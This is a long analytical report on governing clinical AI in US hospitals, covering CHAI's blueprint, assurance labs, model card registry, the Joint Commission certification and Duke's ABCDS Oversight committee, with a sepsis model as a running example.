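A secure system keeps out unauthorised users and so protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its data and functions. A resilient system withstands unexpected events or, if it must fail, fails safely. A health system could show security through access controls and tests of its defences, and resilience through a rehearsed outage plan. For the sepsis model, that plan has to include telling nurses that the alerts have stopped, because they may otherwise assume that a lack of alerts means their patients are not at risk.

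On privacy, CHAI mostly refers to existing law, such as HIPAA, the 1996 federal act that governs the use and disclosure of health information. To meet this element, a US health system would therefore have to show at least that it follows the rules that already apply to it.

### When the elements conflict

CHAI acknowledges that an explanation can make a tool harder to use, depending on how the designers present it. For example, a sepsis alert that lists 30 contributing factors gives more information than a single red number, but a nurse with six patients may not read it. CHAI adds that simpler models are often easier to use, "other tradeoffs aside". One of those tradeoffs is accuracy, because more complex models are sometimes more accurate.

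In another example from NIST, techniques that protect privacy can make a model less accurate when data are sparse. If a hospital removes the records of very small ethnic groups because their members would be easy to identify, it protects their privacy but worsens population bias.

CHAI gives its main advice on such conflicts in its discussion of fairness. It says an organisation should make an informed decision and explicitly weigh its goals, such as performance, fixed costs and profit. NIST does not rank its characteristics either. It reasons that analysis can show how large a trade-off is but cannot settle it, because the answer depends on values, and it asks for a decision that is open and justifiable.

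Both bodies are right that an intensive care unit and a village clinic may need different compromises. But CHAI wants the factors weighed "as desired by the corresponding organization/user", and the patients who live with the result may want something else. CHAI asks health systems to involve community members throughout, but does not explain what should happen if they disagree with the organisation. Khashu (2026), in *Operationalizing trustworthy artificial intelligence in clinical and operational workflows*, makes a similar complaint about broad AI principles. Khashu, who works for the hospital company HCA Healthcare, argues that without a mechanism for managing trade-offs, health systems handle them ad hoc. One department may then choose fuller explanations and another simpler screens, depending only on who attended the meeting.

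### A guide that did not yet exist

Much of the blueprint discusses what a separate document, an "assurance standards guide", can, could or should contain. CHAI shifts from the tool to this guide in its passages on reliability, testing, usability, benefit, safety and transparency. LexBlog, a legal commentary site, called the guide "potential", since nobody had written it.

On safety, for instance, CHAI wants the guide to define how to measure safety, who should record the results, and how to identify and report harm caused by AI. Hospitals need answers to these questions, but CHAI leaves them open. It also leaves open who is responsible for testing, what a health system should do when a model fails, and how much vendors must reveal about proprietary algorithms. For tools already in use, it mentions exemption, a grace period, automatic retirement and added safeguards without choosing among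 them. Although the document's title calls it a blueprint, CHAI describes its work as "a step toward a blueprint".

CHAI is firmer in a few passages, where it calls for robust external evaluation before deployment and for validation on local data or under local conditions. It also wants each health system to make someone responsible for checking that predictive models do not affect groups unequally. Hospitals can act on these points without waiting for a guide, but CHAI sets no numerical thresholds for them, such as a minimum positive predictive value or a maximum gap between groups. Vendors and hospitals might have struggled to agree on thresholds, and no single figure would suit both a sepsis model and one that predicts missed appointments.

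### Definitions before procedures

A hospital committee deciding whether to use a sepsis model with only the blueprint to guide it would know which topics to discuss, but not in what order, who must approve the tool, what counts as a pass or what happens if it fails.

In *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)*, Wells, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object that existing frameworks of this kind tend to be too theoretical or offer too little practical guidance. Their own health system, which covers parts of the Southeast and Midwest, starts with ten screening questions. A tool that raises no concern on any of them is considered low risk, as about half of those reviewed have been. The rest get an in-depth review, and a committee decides whether each high-risk tool can go ahead, needs a pilot or study first, or should not proceed.

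Under this procedure, reviewers assess subgroup performance by answering a single question, whether there is adequate evidence that the tool performs well in all key subgroups. If the answer is "no" or "uncertain", the tool is high risk. Reviewers still have to judge what is adequate, but they know what follows from their answer. Callahan and colleagues also had to create their own procedure. They say they built partly on the blueprint, but they added interviews, report templates and a monthly meeting at which Stanford's leaders review the results.

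In CHAI's defence, a procedure is of little use until people agree on its terms. If one vendor uses "validated" to mean tested on its own data, and another uses it to mean trialled in three hospitals, both will satisfy a rule that requires validation. CHAI argued that conflicting approaches prevent developers and others from knowing which tools to adopt. It also presented the blueprint as a beginning. According to Fox, in *CHAI publishes its blueprint for AI in healthcare*, the coalition hoped to prompt discussion that would eventually lead to standards and implementation guidance.

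A systematic review partly supports this defence. Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, distinguish ethical frameworks, which set out principles, from governance frameworks, which provide the structures and processes to apply them. Even governance frameworks often lack practical detail. Of the 19 they assessed, 17 scored three or less out of seven for implementability, including a 2022 paper on Duke's programme, which scored two.

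The defence justifies the order of events better than it justifies the definitions. A shared definition helps if two hospitals that apply it to the same tool in the same conditions reach the same verdict. Hospitals using CHAI's definition of safety might not, because each would choose its own measures and baseline. The promised detail was also slow to arrive. CHAI issued a draft checklist, CHAI's *Assurance Reporting Checklist (ARC) for Trustworthy Health AI* (2024), 14 months after the blueprint. Its governance playbook for health systems followed in May 2026, as DistilINFO's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbook for Health Systems* (2026) reported. Hospitals that bought tools in the meantime had to write their own procedures, use another organisation's or work without any.

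## Outside checks: assurance labs, registries and certification

A hospital that writes its own review procedure still needs people to carry it out. In the second half of its 2023 blueprint, CHAI proposed that outside bodies do part of this work. Three years later, a hospital can be certified for how it manages AI, but the certification does not cover the tools themselves.

### The plan for labs

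The main proposal was the assurance lab, an independent body that would test AI tools for many health systems. Vendors and health systems could submit tools, and health systems could also have their own processes assessed. A consulting service would advise organisations that lacked experts.

CHAI thought the labs would need an agreed definition of value, registries of tools, shared test environments and standard legal agreements. Value came first because many health systems lose money. CHAI expected health system leaders to care about governance only after seeing what AI could do for patients and the organisation.

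The registry would resemble ClinicalTrials.gov, the public US register of medical studies. Patients could look up the tools used at their hospital, and a doctor could compare two sepsis models and see which populations they came from. CHAI also imagined doctors downloading an algorithm from the registry and running it on a patient's record, which would be a much bigger project than a searchable list.

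The shared test environment, or sandbox, would let a lab run a tool on realistic data without affecting anyone's care. CHAI suggested a federated design, in which the records can stay at each hospital. With some privacy techniques, the vendor would not have to reveal its code, nor the hospital its data. The legal agreement would be a template with boxes to tick, so that lawyers would not have to negotiate a new one for every test.

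Suppose a vendor submits a sepsis model. The vendor and ten hospitals sign the template, and the lab runs the model on each hospital's past records. The lab reports the results in a fixed format and adds them to the registry, where an eleventh hospital can read them before deciding whether to buy the model. However, CHAI would let labs restrict some performance figures to certain users, especially at first. If the eleventh hospital couldn't see those figures, it would lose much of the benefit.

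CHAI also wanted to grade the health systems themselves. Maturity levels would show how well each system could manage AI, and all systems would be expected to reach a minimum level. CHAI did not define the levels, but it named some likely elements: an inventory of tools, rules on which tools need the closest monitoring, and people responsible for oversight. It suggested that similar grades might suit developers, and cited an FDA pilot that had set criteria for software companies instead of individual products.

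### Arguments over the labs

CHAI's main argument for labs was fairness between hospitals. Large medical centres may already have the staff and computers to test tools, while small and rural ones may not. A patient's access to trustworthy AI should not depend on where they live.

Labs would also reduce duplication. If 200 hospitals buy the same sepsis model and each spends 100 hours testing it, they spend 20,000 hours in total, much of it on the same questions. Pooling reports also helps to find rare failures. A small hospital may never notice a fault that affects one patient in 10,000, but a body that collects reports from 100 hospitals could spot the pattern.

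One objection to assurance labs is that a result from one place may not hold in another. *AI Governance*, from the non-profit Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), calls labs useful but warns that they can fall short if their test settings do not reflect the diversity of real patients and care. CHAI partly concedes this by calling for local validation.

A lab's report could still give a hospital a first estimate, though it would be more useful for ruling a tool out than for approving it. Suppose a lab finds that a sepsis model has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and the hospital knows that 2% of its own patients develop sepsis. By the formula given earlier, the model's positive predictive value there would be about 14%, or one correct alert in seven. If that is too few, the hospital can reject the model without running a test. Otherwise, it still needs to check the figure locally,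 and no lab can find out whether the hospital's nurses will answer the alerts.

A second objection is that labs run by CHAI's members would have conflicts of interest, because those members include companies and academic centres that build their own tools. They could be judging a rival's product or their own. CHAI replied that a lab must be independent and should set minimum requirements instead of picking winners. A fixed minimum leaves less room for favouritism, but whoever writes it can choose tests that their own product passes. CHAI did not specify who would own or pay for the labs, or whether its members could run them. Without rules on those points, a hospital would have little reason to trust a lab's independence.

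### The 2024 guide and checklists

CHAI released its *Assurance Standards Guide* (2024) as a draft for public comment on 26 June 2024, after five working groups had met weekly since April 2023. The groups condensed the blueprint's elements into five themes and applied them to six stages, from defining a problem to deploying and monitoring a tool. They also worked through six examples, including a model that predicts asthma attacks in children and a generative tool that searches health records.

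The draft came with the reporting checklist, which turns the guide's advice into evaluation criteria. The pilot-stage part, in CHAI's *Responsible AI Checklist* (2025), has sections for the tool's clinical risk and effect on the population, its expected benefits and limitations, and the evidence behind each answer. It is far closer than the blueprint to a form a committee could fill in.

Like the blueprint, the guide did not settle who should do what. In an editorial note, CHAI promised that future versions would "more crisply identify who is responsible for what actions" at each stage and would separate advice on tools that a hospital develops from advice on tools it buys. The same note appears in CHAI's *Responsible AI Guide* (2025), published the following March, so a hospital that bought its tools still had to work out which of the engineering advice was meant for its vendor.

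By then CHAI had dropped "assurance" from the titles of both the guide and the checklist. Independent review had already become a small part of the work, taking up about one page of a draft of more than 130 pages.

### The model card and registry

CHAI built a version of the registry. Vendors fill in CHAI's model card template with a model's intended use and possible risks, and healthcare companies can consult the completed cards in the registry, according to Healthcare Dive. CHAI previewed the registry in June 2025 with the backing of 36 health systems and AI companies.

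A registry of model cards is more modest than the registry in the blueprint. CHAI had wanted labs to help ensure that registry entries were trustworthy, but a vendor can fill in a model card without any outside test. A card may list a sensitivity of 80% for a sepsis model, and the buyer has to ask who measured it and on which patients. Patients also can't learn from a national list of products which ones their own hospital uses.

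CHAI's model card may matter more after the federal model card requirement ends on 28 December 2026, because hospitals could require it in their contracts instead of creating their own form. CHAI encourages hospitals to ask vendors to submit cards to the registry, but vendors can refuse.

### Guidance with the Joint Commission

CHAI's influence grew when it partnered with the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals. On 11 June 2025, the two announced that they would write playbooks and create a certification programme. The Joint Commission (2025) said the partnership would bring AI guidance to more than 80% of the country's healthcare organisations and programmes. That is the share the partners hoped to reach, and those organisations might not follow the guidance.

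Their first joint product, Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, came out in September 2025. It has seven elements, like the blueprint, but these are things a health system does instead of properties a tool has:

1. Set AI policies and create a governance structure.
2. Protect patients' privacy and tell them how it uses AI.
3. Secure data and limit how others may use it.
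4. Monitor the quality of tools.
5. Report safety events voluntarily, without revealing its identity to the field.
6. Assess risks and bias.
7. Educate and train staff.

The guidance covers both clinical tools and administrative ones, such as billing software. Before buying a tool, a hospital should ask the vendor how it tested the tool and evaluated it for bias, and whether it will adjust or validate the tool on a representative sample of the hospital's patients. The partners recommend CHAI's model card for collecting some of these answers. They do not offer to check whether a tool works, and they state that the guidance is not meant to validate tools.

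The fifth element returns to the blueprint's idea of learning from rare failures. If an update makes a sepsis model miss patients, the hospital should record the event in its ordinary incident system. It can then send the details, without names, to a Patient Safety Organization, a federally listed body that collects confidential reports. That body can compare the case with others and warn the field. The partners chose voluntary reporting because they feared that new rules would hold back innovation. But this means a hospital can keep quiet about a serious problem, and other buyers of the same model will not find out.

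### The eight domains of the 2026 playbooks

The playbooks followed on 27 May 2026. CHAI (2026) reports that more than 150 health AI leaders contributed through workshops and working groups. It describes the result as the baseline controls a health system needs, where a control is a specific safeguard such as a written policy or a required review. CHAI's *Cross-Cutting Work Groups* arranges the playbooks as three organisational domains and five sets of processes, eight in all. The table draws on CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a presentation to health centres in New York.

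| Domain | What it covers | A first step CHAI suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI policy | Permitted and prohibited uses; accountability | List the AI tools already in use |
| 2. Organisational structures | Committee, roles and decision rights | Name a lead for AI governance |
| 3. Organisational resources | Budget, staff and technology | Put governance into the budget cycle |
| 4. Responsible AI lifecycle management and use | Approval, monitoring, incidents and retirement | Write a checklist for use before deployment |
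| 5. Risk and impact assessments | Safety, bias, privacy and equity | Identify high-risk uses |
| 6. Responsible data management and use | Consent, data quality and data agreements | Audit which patient data the tools use |
| 7. Third-party management | Checks on vendors; contract terms | List the AI that vendors supply |
| 8. Education, training and feedback | Training for each use; channels for concerns | Survey staff to find gaps in awareness |

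To meet the first domain, a hospital would list its tools, draft a policy that sets rules by level of risk, appoint an owner for the policy and review it every year. The policy might let doctors use an approved AI scribe but forbid them to paste patient records into a public chatbot. The hospital also has to decide which products the policy covers. William Walders of the Joint Commission told Healthcare Dive that people had asked him whether AI in the laundry's washing machines needed review. He thought it didn't, because a washing machine does not make clinical decisions, but he left the answer to each hospital.

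For the fifth domain, CHAI has a risk tool with 11 questions about patient safety, each with a low, medium or high rating. Three of them work as follows.

| Question | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close is the tool to the patient? | Back-office work with no direct effect on care | An indirect effect, such as scheduling | It informs a clinician's judgement or deals with patients directly |
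| Does a relevant expert review the output before anyone acts on it? | Always | Optional | Never |
| How much can the hospital learn about the training data? | It has complete access | It has partial access | It has no access |

A sepsis model from a secretive vendor would rate high on the first and third questions. It would rate low on the second if a nurse always examines the patient before treatment starts. That rating assumes the nurse actually examines the patient rather than simply deferring to the score, so automation bias could make the model riskier than the form indicates.

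CHAI's example is a chatbot that books clinic appointments. It rates medium on the first question. Its rating on the second is debatable, because a person confirms each appointment only after the chatbot has scheduled it, which may not count as a review before anyone acts. Two hospitals could therefore rate the same chatbot differently, but they would have to discuss the same question, and each would have a written record of its answer.

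Under the seventh domain, a hospital would list every vendor's AI, add terms about AI to its contracts, require information about training data and review each vendor annually. The contract should allow the hospital to audit the vendor and to leave the contract. CHAI supplies example clauses from two large health systems, Mercy and Kaiser Permanente. It acknowledges that community health centres have little power to negotiate such terms.

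### What the certificate covers

The voluntary certification opened at the start of June 2026, days after the playbooks came out. Any healthcare organisation may apply, whether or not the Joint Commission accredits it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* describes the programme more narrowly, as one for hospitals and health systems.

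The standards cover governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, safety and performance monitoring, and transparency and training. They overlap heavily with the playbooks, which "directly informed" the programme, according to CHAI's *Governance Playbook Spotlight* (2026). For example, applicants need a written, organisation-wide AI policy that sets out permitted and prohibited uses, according to Horty Springer (2026), a law firm that advises hospitals. Ken Grubbs of the Joint Commission told Healthcare Dive that applicants also need some form of register of their AI products and a way to track changes to those products.

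The Joint Commission made the standards less prescriptive so that small hospitals could meet them. It had considered specifying who should sit on a governance committee, but Walders said it dropped the idea because in some hospitals the chief operating officer also fixes the boiler. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI* reports that a single programme covers institutions of every size, although the Joint Commission said it would take an applicant's resources into account.

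This flexibility is sensible, but it makes the certificate harder to interpret. A teaching hospital with a team of data scientists and a rural hospital with one part-time manager could both earn it, and a patient could not tell from the certificate how thoroughly either had tested its sepsis model.

Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), New Jersey's largest health network, announced on 29 July that it was the first to earn the certificate. The Joint Commission had reviewed its governance, privacy safeguards, handling of risk and bias, monitoring, communication with patients and staff training. The announcement is evidence that a large organisation can pass, but it includes no performance figures for any tool and no results for patients, so it provides little evidence about whether passing makes care safer.

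The programme is closer to the blueprint's maturity levels than to its labs, because the Joint Commission examines the hospital and leaves the hospital to examine the tool. CHAI's July 2026 list of resources for health centres contains playbooks, testing frameworks and a risk tool, but no lab where a centre could send a product. Labs may still be set up, but for now a hospital that cannot test a tool has better instructions than in 2023 and is otherwise in much the same position.

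### Opposition from Washington

Federal officials were on good terms with CHAI at first. The health department and ONC observed the work on the blueprint and later commented on the 2024 guide before its public release. The relationship worsened under the Trump administration. Healthcare Dive reported that unnamed government officials attacked the coalition in 2025, arguing that it would stifle health technology start-ups with regulation and ultimately worsen patient outcomes.

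CHAI cannot regulate anyone, and its guidance, registry and playbooks are voluntary. The officials' concern is still reasonable, because a voluntary standard can become hard to avoid. If most large hospitals insisted on CHAI's model card, a start-up would have to complete it to sell to them, and a company with 20 employees would find the paperwork harder than Google would. The Joint Commission could also make AI governance a condition of accreditation, as it did with antibiotic programmes in 2017.

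But the lack of a common standard also burdens start-ups. CHAI argued in its 2024 guide that the number of competing standards was a problem for developers who serve many health systems. A start-up that sells to 50 hospitals would probably rather fill in one card than 50 questionnaires.

The claim about patients depends on whether the checks delay useful tools more than they stop harmful ones. The present certificate is unlikely to cause long delays, since vendors can sell products without it. It may also stop few harmful tools, because hospitals still decide which tools to use. The administration prefers light regulation and is withdrawing the federal model card, which leaves hospitals more dependent on private standards like the ones its officials criticised.

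## Duke's checkpoints for clinical algorithms

Duke Health began managing its algorithms under a formal programme in January 2021, more than two years before CHAI published its blueprint. The HAIP and CHAI guidance is voluntary for hospitals, but a Duke team that wants to use an algorithm in patient care must present its evidence to the ABCDS Oversight committee, which can withhold permission.

### Why Duke formed a committee

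Predictive algorithms spread quickly through Duke's hospitals and clinics in 2017 and 2018, and the organisation struggled to tell which were useful and how they affected care and privacy. Michael Pencina, Duke Health's chief data scientist, called this period "relative chaos" in an interview for Tom Smith's *Duke Health's AI Prescription* (2025). Duke formed a committee and based its approach on the FDA's principles for evaluating medical devices. *A framework for the oversight and local deployment* (Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem across American health care, where many hospitals put models into use without a clear idea of their effects, and often without a monitoring plan that could reveal a safety problem.

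Duke's medical school and its health system run the programme together. When Bedoya and colleagues' paper came out, the co-chairs were Pencina, then the school's vice dean for data science, and Eric Poon, the health system's chief health information officer. Three subcommittees support the main committee and give feedback to the teams that present tools. Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee* lists the people who led them. The questions in the table illustrate what each group might ask about a sepsis model.

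| Subcommittee | Posts held by its co-chairs | A question it might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory | Head of regulatory affairs; university lawyer; head of the institutional review board, which approves research on people | Does the law treat this model as a medical device? |
| Evaluation | Biostatistician; obstetrician who directs data science for women's health | Do the tests show that it finds sepsis in Duke's patients? |
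| Implementation and Monitoring | Two doctors with senior posts in medical informatics | Who will answer the alerts, and who will notice if they go wrong? |

The other members included two nurses, a surgeon and an associate dean for innovation, but no patient. Such groups often have no patient members. *AI Governance in Health Systems* (Parker, Economou and Silcox, 2024) found that many health systems wanted patients to take part but saw legal and practical obstacles to showing the full review to people they did not employ. Some consulted existing patient committees or brought in ethicists instead.

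### Which tools staff must register

Staff must register every electronic algorithm that may affect patient care at Duke. Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke* divides these algorithms into three types:

- Data-driven models find relationships in data by statistics or machine learning. The sepsis model is one.
- Clinical consensus models are formulas or rules based on expert opinion or published research, such as a points score that a group of specialists has agreed on. They always give the same result for the same inputs.
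- Standard-of-care models have the support of medical evidence, a medical society or a clinical guideline.

Parker and colleagues report that some other health systems have a narrower scope, with committees that review only machine learning or only software that the whole organisation uses. Duke's rule means more paperwork, but this is justified, since a points score with a badly chosen cut-off can miss sick patients just as a machine-learning model can, and doctors may question the score less because it is familiar.

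The committee keeps the registrations in a central registry. Parker and colleagues show why a hospital might need one. In September 2022, California's attorney general began asking hospital chief executives for a list of the commercial decision-making tools they used, with the purpose of each and the person responsible for checking it for unequal effects. A hospital without an inventory would have had to search department by department. Duke is in North Carolina, outside his jurisdiction, but its committee needs the same information to find a tool's owner if the tool starts to fail.

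A registry misses any tool that staff don't report to it. In the health systems that Parker and colleagues studied, some tools escaped review, and AI that vendors added to software already in use was especially hard to spot. Some organisations therefore placed checks in their purchasing and IT departments. Similarly, by October 2025 Duke had a single intake for technology decisions, with extra oversight for AI, according to *Duke Health Tightens AI Governance, Scales Pilots* (2025). This should catch new purchases better than updates to old ones.

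### How risk affects the review

Pencina considers risk assessment one of the three core parts of governance, along with the inventory and the review process. In his interview with Tom Smith, he stressed how much harm a small error could do and whether a doctor checks the output before a patient sees it. By these criteria, a sepsis model is high-risk because a missed case can be fatal. A generative tool that drafts replies to patients' messages is less risky if a doctor must approve every reply, although a busy doctor may approve a draft without reading it closely.

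Duke also has a shorter route, the Fast Track, with its own draft form from May 2024 for each checkpoint. Duke Health's *Impact Potential Checkpoint* (2024) is the form for the earliest review. Each team briefly summarizes the case for going ahead and assesses what would happen if the tool gave a false alarm, missed a case or hallucinated (made something up). The other evidence the team provides depends on the kind of tool.

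| Kind of tool | Additional evidence at the Impact Potential checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Built outside Duke | Published evidence that it is valid; a plan for testing it at Duke |
| Cleared by the FDA | Proof of clearance; training materials for users; outside test results and details of the input data, where available |
| Based on clinical consensus | The full formula, with every input and its weight |
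| Probabilistic, such as a risk score | The vendor's description of the model; reasons for the threshold chosen at Duke, where these apply |
| Developed or tested with an outside partner | Data-sharing agreements |

The Fast Track can accept vendors' machine-learning models as well as simple formulas. FDA-cleared tools still need review. The forms do not specify which tools are too risky for the Fast Track. This matters because a team in a hurry has a reason to describe its tool as low-risk.

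### Four phases and the reviews between them

*Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026), a review led from Duke, defines the four phases of a tool's life under ABCDS Oversight.

| Phase | What happens | Who sees the output |
|---|---|---|
| Model development | The team builds the model and tests it on past data | The project team |
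| Silent evaluation | The model runs on live clinical data without sending alerts | The project team |
| Effectiveness evaluation | A small group uses the tool, and the team compares it with existing practice | Selected clinicians |
| General deployment | The tool enters normal care on a larger scale, with regular monitoring | All intended users |

Suppose an emergency doctor at Duke wants to use a vendor's sepsis model. The vendor has already built it, so the doctor's team has to find out whether it works on Duke's past patients. The team registers the model and prepares for the Impact Potential checkpoint. It must decide what counts as a true case of sepsis, because the model's measured accuracy can depend on the definition. It then compares the model's scores with past records, and clinicians check the results by reading the charts of a small, representative group of patients. The team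 also submits a diagram of the new workflow, a mock-up of the screen and a list of the actions doctors and nurses would take after an alert.

At this checkpoint, the committee judges whether the tool is promising enough to take further, without yet having seen how the model performs on live data. The team learns this in the silent evaluation and takes the results to the next review, along with plans for training and monitoring, as set out in Duke Health's *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024).

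If the committee agrees, the tool enters its effectiveness evaluation. Nurses on a few wards receive the alerts, and the team compares the results with ordinary practice and checks whether the nurses respond. This phase can reveal automation bias or a badly designed screen. If the results are good, the hospital can extend the tool to its other wards. The team then has to report on the tool's performance and use at a later review, which also has a form, Duke Health's *Sustained Impact Checkpoint* (2024).

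The project team gathers the evidence and recommends going ahead, and the committee decides whether to let the tool proceed, require the team to get approval from the institutional review board first, or withhold permission. In Healthcare Innovation's *Duke Health's Eric Poon, M.D., on Roll-Out of AI-Based Documentation Tool* (2025), Poon said that a clinical group presents its evidence for trying a technology and states how it will evaluate it. After the trial, the group has to show that the tool is making a difference before the committee gives the tool "the green light to continue". He said Duke does not ask for exhaustive proof before a trial because it wants to encourage innovation.

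Poon's main example in the interview was an AI scribe. Duke ran a small safety pilot, then tried two competing products with 160 clinicians. It chose Abridge, partly because of the company's plans and philosophy, and in January 2025 began offering it to 5,000 clinicians at more than 150 clinics. Use was optional. Poon, who used the scribe himself, said he had not heard so much praise for a technology in a long time, and that the praise made the decision much easier for Duke's leaders. His remark suggests that executives, as well as the committee, had a large part in the decision.

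Duke thought it had enough evidence to begin rolling out the scribe while it was still studying whether the tool reduced burnout or improved productivity. Clinicians' praise is good evidence that they will use a scribe, but weaker evidence that its notes are complete. Duke could reasonably accept that evidence for a tool whose drafts doctors can correct. The same standard would be too low for a sepsis model, because doctors have nothing to correct when the model misses a case.

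### From principles to evaluation criteria

At first, the committee had a framework but no detailed, uniform criteria. Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues (2024), in *Translating ethical and quality principles*, tried to make reviews more objective by writing an Implementation Guide. For each of five groups of principles, the guide gives the criteria that reviewers use and the evidence that would show a tool meets them. The Fast Track forms use almost the same five headings.

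| Principle | What it means for a sepsis model | Evidence a team might submit |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical value and safety | Alerts lead to better care, and the benefit outweighs the harm from errors | Tests on past patients; chart review |
| Fairness and equity | The model works for all groups of patients | Fairness results from the same tests |
| Usability, reliability and adoption | Nurses can understand the alert and act on it | Workflow diagram; screenshots |
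| Regulatory compliance | Duke knows whether federal rules on devices or research apply | FDA documents, where they exist |
| Transparency | Staff can find out what the model is for and how it works | Registration form; fact sheet for users |

The guide helps a project team collect the right evidence before the meeting instead of learning afterwards what was missing. It also makes it harder for reviewers to demand more from an unpopular project than from a favourite one.

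However, the Fast Track forms set no thresholds for passing, such as a minimum positive predictive value for a sepsis model. They list evidence under the heading "Potential Supportive Evidence", so a team may not need every item. Two groups of reviewers could disagree about the same submission. The procedure that Wells and colleagues describe is stricter in one respect, because any doubt about subgroup performance makes a tool high-risk. Duke's approach leaves more room for judgement, which is useful when the tools range from points scores to AI scribes, but it makes decisions harder for outsiders to check.

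Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues illustrate the guide with four technologies at different phases, all evaluated at Duke. They conclude that the process can lead to safer, fairer and more effective algorithms. Four examples can show that reviewers can use the guide, but not how often it improves a tool or whether the same teams would have fixed the same faults without it.

### Counting the tools

Bedoya and colleagues reported that the programme was managing 52 models in 2022, so the committee had a substantial workload within about 18 months of starting. The count leaves out any models the committee turned down, so it cannot be used to judge how strict the committee was. Duke's public accounts of the programme do not include a more recent total, the number of approvals and refusals, or the time a review takes.

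Other health systems have published more. At the University of California, Davis, a committee that started in March 2021 had evaluated 20 models and approved 14, some on condition of a successful pilot, according to UC Davis Health's *Analytics Oversight Committee*. Some of the other six may still have been waiting for a decision. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* covers nine applications at another large health system, which had made ten deployments, retired two tools and decided against deploying one.

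A committee that reviews carefully could still refuse few tools, because teams may drop weak proposals once they see the forms or improve them after a first discussion. A useful report from Duke would therefore also count the tools that teams withdrew or changed during review. Review times would also help other hospitals work out how many staff such a committee needs.

### Changes up to 2026

Duke designed the programme for prediction models and has had to adapt it for generative tools. Pencina told Tom Smith that the principles did not account for generative AI but that Duke could adjust them quickly. One such adjustment is the mention of hallucinations in the 2024 forms. According to Duke Health's *Publications*, Duke researchers have also created a method for evaluating AI scribes and studied a tool that drafts replies to patients' messages. The drafts had a good tone and were easy to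 read, but some were incomplete.

ABCDS Oversight is now the main initiative of the Duke Health AI Evaluation and Governance Program. The programme also produces research and guidance, such as a white paper on AI safety written with the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy (2026). By July 2026, Chris Lindsell had become the medical school's vice dean for data science and AI, according to Duke Health.

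Duke also worked with the technology consultancy Avanade on governance software for the programme, called SAIGE (Smart AI Governance Engine). In July 2025 Duke had just finished a late-stage pilot, and Pencina expected full deployment by the end of that year. He said the software made the review process more streamlined and, in many ways, feasible and sustainable. His remark suggests that the committee's work is demanding, though he was speaking as a partner in the product.

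In March 2026 Duke Health's *News & Events* listed a webinar for Duke staff and students on updates to the programme's policy and practice. The forms that teams fill in today may therefore differ from those of May 2024.

### What a committee can do that a document cannot

Duke's committee can stop a tool, which a document cannot do on its own. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, a systematic review, describes Duke's checkpoints as "software regulatory stop points". If a hospital has only CHAI's blueprint, a head of department could read its passage on local validation and still launch a sepsis model without validating it locally. At Duke, that person would have to explain the missing validation to the committee.

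Parker and colleagues found that some committees can veto a tool, while others only advise executives or the manager who pays for it. An advisory committee's objection still matters somewhat, because an executive who overrules it has to take responsibility for the risk. But an executive who badly wants the tool can continue the project and tell the committee to find ways to reduce the risk.

Committees can also ask follow-up questions. If a vendor reports that its sepsis model has 80% sensitivity, and a reviewer notices that every test patient came from intensive care, the committee can ask for results from ordinary wards and postpone its decision until they arrive. Committees can also remember earlier reviews, so when another department proposes a similar model two years later, the reviewers know what went wrong with the last one.

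This oversight takes a lot of skilled staff time. Parker and colleagues found that governance required substantial resources at every health system they studied, and were told that it could not keep relying on volunteers. Some organisations had teams of only one to three people, who sometimes relied more on the developer's performance figures. A small hospital could easily copy Duke's forms but would struggle to find a biostatistician, a regulatory lawyer and two informatics doctors to review them.

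Meetings are also slower than software. *AEGIS* (2026) proposes a system that uses preset thresholds to approve a model, approve it conditionally, send it for clinical review or reject it. In a test with successive versions of a sepsis model, one version got conditional approval because its data had drifted between sites, and the next went to clinical review because its performance had fallen below a fixed reference. *AEGIS* contrasts this system with periodic human review at Duke and lists Duke's method for detecting drift as "not specified".

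That comparison favours the paper's own product and understates what Duke's process covers, since Duke asks each team for performance measures and a monitoring schedule in its Real-World Readiness form. But Duke's monitoring did have a gap. In June 2025, Pencina told Axios (*Duke researchers examine AI safety in a health care setting*, 2025) that health systems still needed to build continuous monitoring, and that Duke intended to introduce its own framework internally first. Automatic thresholds would suit continuous monitoring well, but they would not show that nurses had begun to ignore the alerts, and people would still have to choose the thresholds. A hospital that bought such a system would therefore still need a committee.

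### Judging its own products

The most serious objection to Duke's arrangement is that Duke reviews tools it has built, chosen or hopes to sell. On its Real-World Readiness form, Duke asks for finalised commercial plans for any of its algorithms that others will use. Some staff of the Duke Institute for Health Innovation helped to write the 2022 paper, and the institute lists "a community of entrepreneurship" among its aims (Duke Institute for Health Innovation, 2024). When Duke chose Abridge, it was also exploring whether to develop further products with the company. Rejecting a tool in such cases could cost Duke money or embarrass a colleague.

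The reviewers are also close to the people they review. One co-chair of the Evaluation Subcommittee develops prediction models, according to the biographies published with Bedoya and colleagues' paper. This expertise makes him a better judge of other people's models, but he would need to step aside when the committee considered his own. The committee also depends on evidence gathered by the project team, which usually wants the tool approved.

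Duke has a stake in the review method too. Pencina told HIT Consultant that ABCDS Oversight would be the basis for SAIGE, a platform that Avanade also intends for other health systems. Published evidence that the method often failed would make the platform harder to sell.

There are good replies to the objection. Duke treats the patients and may have to pay if a tool harms them, so it has a strong reason to find faults. According to Parker and colleagues, Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, warned in 2024 that health systems would "end up holding the bag on liability". The committee also includes a lawyer, a regulatory specialist and the head of the research ethics board, whose careers do not depend on whether a particular algorithm succeeds. Most importantly, outside testing cannot replace checking how a tool performs on the hospital's own wards.

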